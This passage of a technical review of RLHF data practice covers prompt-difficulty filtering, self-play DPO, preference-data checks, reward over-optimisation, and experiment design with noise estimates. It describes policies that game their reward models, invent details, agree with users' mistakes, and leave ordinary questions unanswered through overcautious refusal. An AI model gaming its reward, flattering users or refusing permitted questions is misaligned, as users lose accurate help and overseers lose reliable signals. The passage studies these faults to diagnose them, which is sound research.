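
Omitting the division makes training less sensitive to small random differences in score, but it does not help when the reward model scores the wrong answer much higher. For preference rewards, a prompt's usefulness depends on whether better responses get higher scores, which cannot be determined from the average or spread of the scores.

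### Filtering prompts with checkable answers

Rufus-Air's difficulty filter keeps problems that the policy sometimes solves. Chang and colleagues adapted it to each stage:

| Stage | Source of the reward | Removed as too easy | Removed as too hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Programs | Solved more than 80% of the time | Never solved by the policy or never by a stronger model |
| Coding | Unit tests | Solved in all four attempts | Never solved by a stronger model |
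| Instruction following | Programs and an AI judge | Solved in more than 80% of eight attempts | Not solved by a stronger model in four attempts |
| General tool use | Programs | Solved reliably | Never solved |
| Coding with tools | Unit tests | Solved reliably | Never solved |
| Search | AI judge | Solved without tools, or in at least half of eight attempts with tools | Never solved |

The check with a stronger model helps remove faulty problems, because a problem that neither model can solve may have a wrong reference answer or a broken test. In the coding stage, the team kept problems that the policy had failed in all four attempts if the stronger model had solved them, because the policy might succeed later. In the reasoning stage, the team also filtered prompts during training. At each step, it sampled answers to 1,024 prompts, four times as many as it needed, and kept only the prompts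 whose answers had an average reward above 0 and at most 0.8. As the policy improved, problems that had been too hard entered this range automatically.

The 80% cut-off is stricter than it needs to be to avoid groups with identical rewards, since only 3% of 16-answer groups at that success rate have them. But the policy has little room to improve on problems it already solves 80% of the time. The search stage was stricter still and kept about 2,200 of 36,614 questions. Chang and colleagues credit much of the recipe's success in reasoning to filtering, but they compare models before and after whole stages, so the filter's contribution is unclear. They describe no difficulty filter for the final RLHF stage, where a reward model scored the answers.

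*ThinkPrior* offers a more controlled test. Its method makes an initial estimate of each problem's difficulty from how often a smaller model solves it in 16 attempts. It then picks the problems most likely to produce both passes and failures, and updates the estimates as the policy answers them. Sha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 250 mathematics problems for 60 steps and compared this method with other ways of picking problems, including DAPO, which discards groups of answers that all get the same reward and generates more until the batch is full. They averaged the results over three runs.

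| Selection | Answers generated per step | Groups with equal rewards, first ten steps | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64 | 37.9% | 54.5% |
| ThinkPrior | 64 | 13.8% | 56.1% |
| DAPO | about 138 | 36.2% | 60.5% |
| ThinkPrior with DAPO | about 123 | 15.8% | 60.5% |

DAPO replaced the wasted groups, which raised accuracy by 6 points but required more than twice as many generated answers. Adding ThinkPrior cut the number of generated answers by 10.6% without changing the accuracy. In a larger comparison, with 16 runs per method, ThinkPrior by itself reduced early waste by 55% relative to a version without the initial estimates. Its effect on accuracy was uncertain, with a difference of 0.7 points (95% confidence interval from −2.2 to 3.5).

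Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, also favour intermediate difficulty. They train a small model to predict the policy's success rate on each prompt from its results on all the others, and they choose varied batches of suitable difficulty. On mathematics and logic problems, they report training up to twice as fast as with random selection. For checkable rewards, the evidence consistently supports avoiding problems the policy always or never solves, and the most dependable benefit is less wasted computing.

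### Hard prompts in self-play DPO

*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied prompt difficulty with a preference reward. In self-play DPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Xiao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and treated prompts with a low mean reward as hard. For DPO they used five answers per prompt. They compared the hardest quarter of the prompts with random samples of the same size from the rest. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores.

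| Starting model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT only | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Hard prompts still improved all three models, but they improved two of them less than easier prompts did. Removing the hardest quarter of the full dataset slightly improved the Tülu and Mistral models. Keeping only the easiest 30% helped more. Tülu scored 38.9 with the easiest 30%, compared with 34.4 with the full dataset and 33.5 with a random 30%. The gain over the full dataset was smaller on Arena-Hard, from 38.8 to 40.1.

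This looks like the reverse of Pre-PPO, which keeps only low-scoring prompts, though both teams found that more prompts were not better.

### What could explain the disagreement

One difference is that PPO samples new answers as the policy improves, so a prompt that is too hard at first may become useful later, whereas self-play DPO uses answers sampled before training. If the model answers a prompt well 5% of the time, five samples include a good answer only 23% of the time, so even the chosen answer is usually bad. But when Xiao and colleagues took 20 samples for the hardest prompts, which would raise this chance to 64%, the results did not improve. Using chosen answers from Llama 3 70B did not help either, and in one setting it lowered Tülu's score to 26.1. Training on easy prompts before hard ones also brought no gain. A shortage of good answers therefore does not seem to be the main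 problem, unless the reward model failed to recognise them.

ByteDance's models were also three to twenty times larger than those Xiao and colleagues trained. But size alone cannot be the explanation, because the gap was 5.3 points for Tülu 3 8B and only 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of the same size and family. The two differ in their earlier training, since the Tülu model had only been through SFT. Xiao and colleagues conclude that more capable models tolerate hard prompts better. If so, ByteDance's larger models may have learned from prompts that would have been little use to a weaker model.

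The type of reward probably matters more than the difficulty of the prompts. ByteDance found that Pre-PPO had discarded mathematics and logic prompts on which the policy's answers differed only in small details, as well as creative-writing and role-play prompts on which the answers differed widely. Returning the mathematics and logic prompts to the training set improved the results slightly. The benefit of Pre-PPO therefore seems to have come mainly from removing high-scoring creative prompts, for which the reward model had no known solution to compare against. Pre-PPO may have worked because it avoided a misleading reward, not because it kept hard prompts.

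The two scores also measure different things. ByteDance's score compares the policy with a reference answer after a first round of PPO, so a very high score may mean the policy has exploited the reward model. Xiao and colleagues used raw reward scores from before DPO, when the model could not yet have learned to do this. Raw scores are not comparable across prompts, so a low mean can indicate either a hard prompt or a type of prompt to which the reward model gives low scores whatever the answer. ByteDance normalised scores within each domain to limit this problem, whereas Xiao and colleagues ranked the whole pool together. Their easiest 30% may therefore contain a different mix of subjects. They tested the models only on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which would not have clearly shown any loss of ability in mathematics or factual knowledge.

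Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's biases can distort their measure of difficulty, but they offer some evidence that the measure reflects real difficulty. When GPT-4o rated the difficulty of 800 prompts, its ratings and their measure placed a prompt in the same quarter more than 85% of the time. A second reward model ranked the prompts similarly, with a correlation of 0.72, and keeping the easiest 30% also helped with two other reward models. But a reward model that can identify a hard prompt may still be unable to pick the better of two answers to it. DPO learns from that choice, and these checks did not test it. Raising the quality of the chosen answers did not help, which an unreliable reward model would explain as well as a weak policy would. However, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned almost as much from its hard prompts as from its easier ones, which would be surprising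 if the reward model could not judge answers to hard prompts at all.

With a preference reward, a team therefore shouldn't keep or drop a prompt just because it scores low. The agreement test that screens new prompt sources works here too. Low-scoring prompts that pass it are hard but usable, and a capable model may benefit from them. High-scoring prompts especially need the test after a trial run, because ByteDance found the worst reward hacking among them. For a small model that has only been through SFT, self-play DPO without the hardest quarter of the prompts is also worth trying. It cuts training by a quarter and did no harm to either model that Xiao and colleagues tested this way.

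## Testing a data choice before trusting it

To find out whether a new prompt source or form of feedback improves the finished model, a team has to train one model with it and another without it, which takes a lot of compute. When Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model, one PPO run took three days on a large cluster of Google's AI processors and one DPO run took nine hours. Checks on the data take far less compute and can expose a bad dataset early, but they cannot prove that a dataset is good.

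### Checks on the preference data

The simplest check is to have a second judge label a few hundred of the same pairs. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an agreement rate of 76% for summaries, close to the 73% among InstructGPT's labellers. Two judges who guess agree half the time, so 73% is slightly less than halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. Labelling errors also limit how well a reward model can score on held-out labels. At the 16% error rate estimated earlier from InstructGPT's agreement, a flawless reward model would match only 84% of the labels. Agreement well below these rates suggests vague instructions or answers that barely differ. High agreement is less informative, because judges who share a liking for long answers also agree with each other.

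To check for length bias, a team can count how often the chosen answer is the longer one, and test the rule "pick the longer answer" on the same held-out pairs as the reward model. If the rule gets 62% right and the reward model 64%, the reward model may have learned little besides length. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that a policy's answers won't grow longer. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs in which the shorter answer won 55.6% of the time, but the answers of one group of policies still grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

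Shen and colleagues propose three further measures. They tested them on four public datasets with reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

**Scale** is the accuracy that a reward model gains each time the dataset doubles. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave the largest gain, at 2.4–4.7% per doubling, and larger reward models gained less. On the outside pairs in RewardBench, more training data often didn't improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the best safety results at every size, and 10,000 pairs from it outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues suggest reporting how much the full dataset improves on a 10–25% subset. If the full dataset adds almost nothing, the next batch of labels should cover different prompts.

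**Noise invariance** is the share of its accuracy that a reward model keeps when the team deliberately swaps the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. With 30% of the labels swapped, Llama 2 7B kept 94.6% of its accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes, 93.3% on UltraFeedback, 84.9% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 78.9% on HH-RLHF. These percentages overstate how well the model withstands noise, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model whose best accuracy is 65% would keep 77% of it by guessing. The swaps also pushed the predicted preferences towards 50%, shrinking the gaps between scores as random errors do, so a reward model can keep its accuracy and still become a worse training signal.

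**Information content** measures how different the two answers in a pair are. The team turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Shen and colleagues labelled pairs below 0.8 "high information". Training on these pairs instead of a random sample of the same size often helped the smallest reward model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more. The measure can also be misleading, because two medical answers that differ only in the dose are very similar, but comparing them is valuable.

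Shen and colleagues trained no policies, so none of the three measures has a proven link to the quality of the final model. The measures are most useful for describing a dataset and spotting problems.

### Why a rising reward can mislead

The average reward is the easiest number to watch during training, but it almost always rises because the algorithm is designed to raise it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how real quality changes in the meantime. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on labels from this large model, then optimised policies against the smaller models. At first, the true reward (the large model's score) rose along with the smaller model's score. Later, it fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, which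 is called over-optimisation.

For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before training, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The table shows the curve for invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, with a reward score that grows in proportion to $d$, roughly as Gao and colleagues observed.

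| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 7.4 | 16 | 54.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| True reward | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0 |

A team that stopped at the highest score in this table would have ended up no better off than when it started. More preference data raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for one pass on four times as much data helped substantially, but repeating the original data four times did not help.

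DPO has no separate reward score to watch, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits the win rates of models trained with DPO and related methods, and that correcting for length did not stop the decline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues which found that collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but that the gains shrink with each round.

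How far can more labels push back the limit? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound on the gain in true reward:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the rest. In this model, the best of $n$ answers lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the average. With $p=1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$, and doubling from 60,000 to 120,000 raises it by only 3%.

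In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the best true reward grew about this slowly, even with a third of the labels wrong. However, a plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well. They added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each prompt, so the experiments do not separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts. They also picked the best of many samples instead of training a policy.

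Wang and colleagues did train policies, and they used a KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues mostly left out. The true reward, measured here as the average of two stronger reward models, levelled off and hardly fell. By the end of training, 41–66% of the increase in the reward score was not matched by an increase in the true reward. With a KL penalty, over-optimisation may therefore usually appear as a plateau in outside scores rather than a visible decline.

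### Why an accurate reward model can mislead

Accuracy on held-out pairs seems a safer guide than the reward, since the policy cannot influence it. But Ivison and colleagues found that large differences in accuracy barely affected the trained policy:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 answers | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture of six datasets | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
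| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture of six datasets | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The last two columns average different sets of benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a column. The wider mixture raised the smaller reward model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the average after PPO fell by 0.6. The only overall gain came with the larger UltraFeedback reward model, and most of it was in school mathematics. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily lead to stronger policies.

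One explanation is that accuracy counts every mistake equally, while optimisation depends on the order of the best answers. Suppose one reward model reverses the order within the better half of all answers, and another reverses it within the worse half. Each model is 75% accurate, because a quarter of random pairs have both answers in the reversed half. Strong optimisation against the first model leads to an answer no better than a typical one from before training, while strong optimisation against the second leads to the best answer. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses both kinds of error. When the reward model was wrong about the best answers, the policy's win rate looked acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapsed as the divergence grew. A team should therefore measure accuracy separately on pairs where both answers are good.

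Equally accurate reward models can also produce policies with opposite faults. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model from Qwen3 and one from Llama 3.2, both 79.8% accurate, and used both to train small Qwen and Llama policies. They then asked the policies 300 factual questions, and also asked them about 300 things that do not exist, such as studies, laws and towns.

| Policy | Reward model | Correct answers | Questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
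|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (SFT) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (SFT) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model favoured confident details, so its policies answered nearly everything. The Llama reward model favoured responses that seemed diligent, and its policies explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. Both reward models learned from the same pool of preference pairs, but the Qwen model used only 3,000 of them, because more would have made it more accurate than the Llama model. The difference may come from the base model, the amount of data or both. Whatever the cause, a team could not have predicted these faults from the reward models' accuracy or from reading the preference pairs.

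Accuracy is still useful for rejecting reward models, since the lowest-scoring ones in the PPO experiments of *RewardBench 2* did lead to worse policies.

### A comparison in full

Suppose a team wants to know whether DPO works better on new prompts or on prompts reused from SFT. The team draws 30,000 prompts of each kind from the same sources and collects one preference pair for each prompt. The same models write the answers, and the same judge compares them under the same instructions. Both groups of runs start from one SFT checkpoint and make the same number of updates. If the team used PPO, the two groups would also need the same RL prompts and reward models trained from the same base model.

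Datasets being compared must have the same number of labels, because that number can change the result. Ivison and colleagues measured a truthfulness score of 67.4 after DPO on 500,000 pairs from StackExchange, a technical forum. With 60,908 pairs from the same dataset, the score was 56.2, about the same as before training. Anyone comparing the larger version with a small dataset from another source would have mistaken the effect of its size for an effect of the forum's content.

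A KL penalty tuned for the old data can put the new data at a disadvantage, so the team should try the same few training settings for both groups on a separate set of development prompts, then fix the choice. Giving one group extra attempts biases the comparison in its favor. If chance moves a score by a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of five runs with identical settings will on average score about 0.6 points above their mean.

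Each group should have several runs, perhaps five, with different random seeds. If the pool is large enough, each run should also use a fresh draw of 30,000 prompts, because results from a single draw may depend on that particular sample.

For the main test, the team needs prompts from outside all the training sources, not just held-out training prompts. Wang and colleagues used separate sets for the reward model, reinforcement learning and testing, but all three came from UltraFeedback, which rarely contains unanswerable questions. They found the invented details only because they wrote extra questions to look for them. An AI judge for this test should come from a different model family than the model that labelled the data, and should see each pair of answers in both orders.

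The team also has to check for lost abilities. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch its GPT-4o update measured sycophancy. Amazon noticed the decline in coding in its Rufus-Air trials because it measured more than the reward. A reasonable minimum is to test coding, mathematics, precise instructions, harmful requests, false hints from the user and unanswerable questions.

Finally, the team should write down in advance what improvement it is looking for, how much loss it will accept and which checkpoint it will test. If it chose the checkpoint after seeing the results, it could pick one to support almost any conclusion. When Ivison and colleagues extended a PPO run to three passes over the prompts, the IFEval score peaked after about half a pass and the GSM8K score after one, while the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising.

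### How much of a difference is noise

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/805}\approx1.8$ percentage points and a 95% margin of about 3.5 points either way. If two models are each compared with the same baseline and the team treats the results as independent, the margin on the difference between them is about 4.9 points. Comparing the two models' answers directly, or analysing the results prompt by prompt, usually narrows this margin.

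This margin covers only the choice of test prompts. Training the same model again with another seed also changes the result. Suppose the team pairs each run on new prompts with a run on reused ones and measures the win rate between them. If $s$ is the standard deviation that training alone causes in this win rate, then with $k$ pairs of runs and $n$ test prompts the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{k}+\frac{50^2}{n}}$$

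percentage points. With $s=2$, which is an assumption, the 95% margins are:

| | 805 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of runs | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Five pairs of runs | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The team needs both more runs and more prompts. The true margins for five pairs are somewhat wider, because the team has to estimate $s$ from only five results.

Published studies rarely report how much results vary between seeds. Ivison and colleagues report averages of 62.2 and 61.7 for what they describe as the same PPO set-up. That half-point gap may be ordinary variation, and it is nearly as large as the 0.6 points they gained from a bigger reward model and the 0.7 from per-aspect ratings. On AlpacaEval 2, Pan and colleagues measured a gain of up to 2.9 points when the rejected answers were worse, which is also within the range of chance for single runs. Their gain of 10.7 points when the chosen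 answers were better is well outside that range. Many published differences between data mixes are small enough to need more evidence than one run.

Checks for lost abilities also raise false alarms. If nothing has changed and a team tests 11 abilities at the usual 5% level, there is a 43% chance that at least one will appear to have changed, assuming independent errors. A single unexpected drop is a reason to repeat the run before blaming the data.

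### From symptoms to causes

If a decline persists across runs, the next step is to find which part of the data caused it. One way is to remove a suspected feature from the answers and score them again. Wang and colleagues wrote eight automatic rewrites that each deleted one feature, such as formatting or closing summaries, and left the rest of the text unchanged. For the Qwen policy trained with the Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the reward that the true score did not support. With the Llama reward model, it accounted for at most 4%.

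It also helps to test the SFT model. The SFT models in the table above already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, so preference training was not the original source of that fault. Both reward models gave answers about the same score whether or not they followed a user's wrong hint, and the policies followed such hints about as often after training as before. A fault that has little effect on the reward score can thus persist without growing, while one that raises the score tends to grow.

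Comparing algorithms can help narrow down why a model lost coding ability. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model on 60,908 pairs from Nectar, DPO lowered its coding score from 45.1 to 39.0, while with PPO the score was 45.6. PPO trains the policy on its own answers, so the drop under DPO may have come from the answers in the dataset rather than from the judgements of which answers were better.

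| Symptom | Likely causes in the data | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but outside scores stay flat | RL prompts that the reward model judges badly, or preference pairs unlike the policy's current answers | Have people compare early and late answers for each kind of prompt. Trouble with only a few kinds points to the prompts, and trouble everywhere to the pairs. |
| Answers grow longer | Judges liked length itself, or longer answers had more useful content | Have people compare old and new answers of similar length. If they see no improvement, the model gained little besides length. |
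| Coding gets worse | Wrong judgements about code, or poor code in the dataset's answers | Train with PPO on the same pairs. If coding recovers, suspect the answers. |
| The model agrees more with users' mistakes | Judges favoured agreement, or the demonstrations did | Ask questions with and without a wrong hint, before and after preference training. |
| The model invents details | Preferences for specific answers over honest uncertainty, or a habit from SFT | Ask about things that do not exist, and test the SFT model too. |
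| Ordinary questions go unanswered | Too many pairs that favour refusal, or a reward model that overrates caution | Retrain the reward model without the refusal pairs and see whether it still scores evasive answers higher. |
| More headings and lists | Judges liked the formatting, or the formatted answers were better in other ways | Strip the formatting from both answers and have the judges compare them again. |
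| An AI judge's win rate rises but other scores fall | The test judge and the labelling judge share a bias, or the prompts neglect other abilities | Repeat the test with an unrelated judge. If the gain remains, look at the mix of prompts. |
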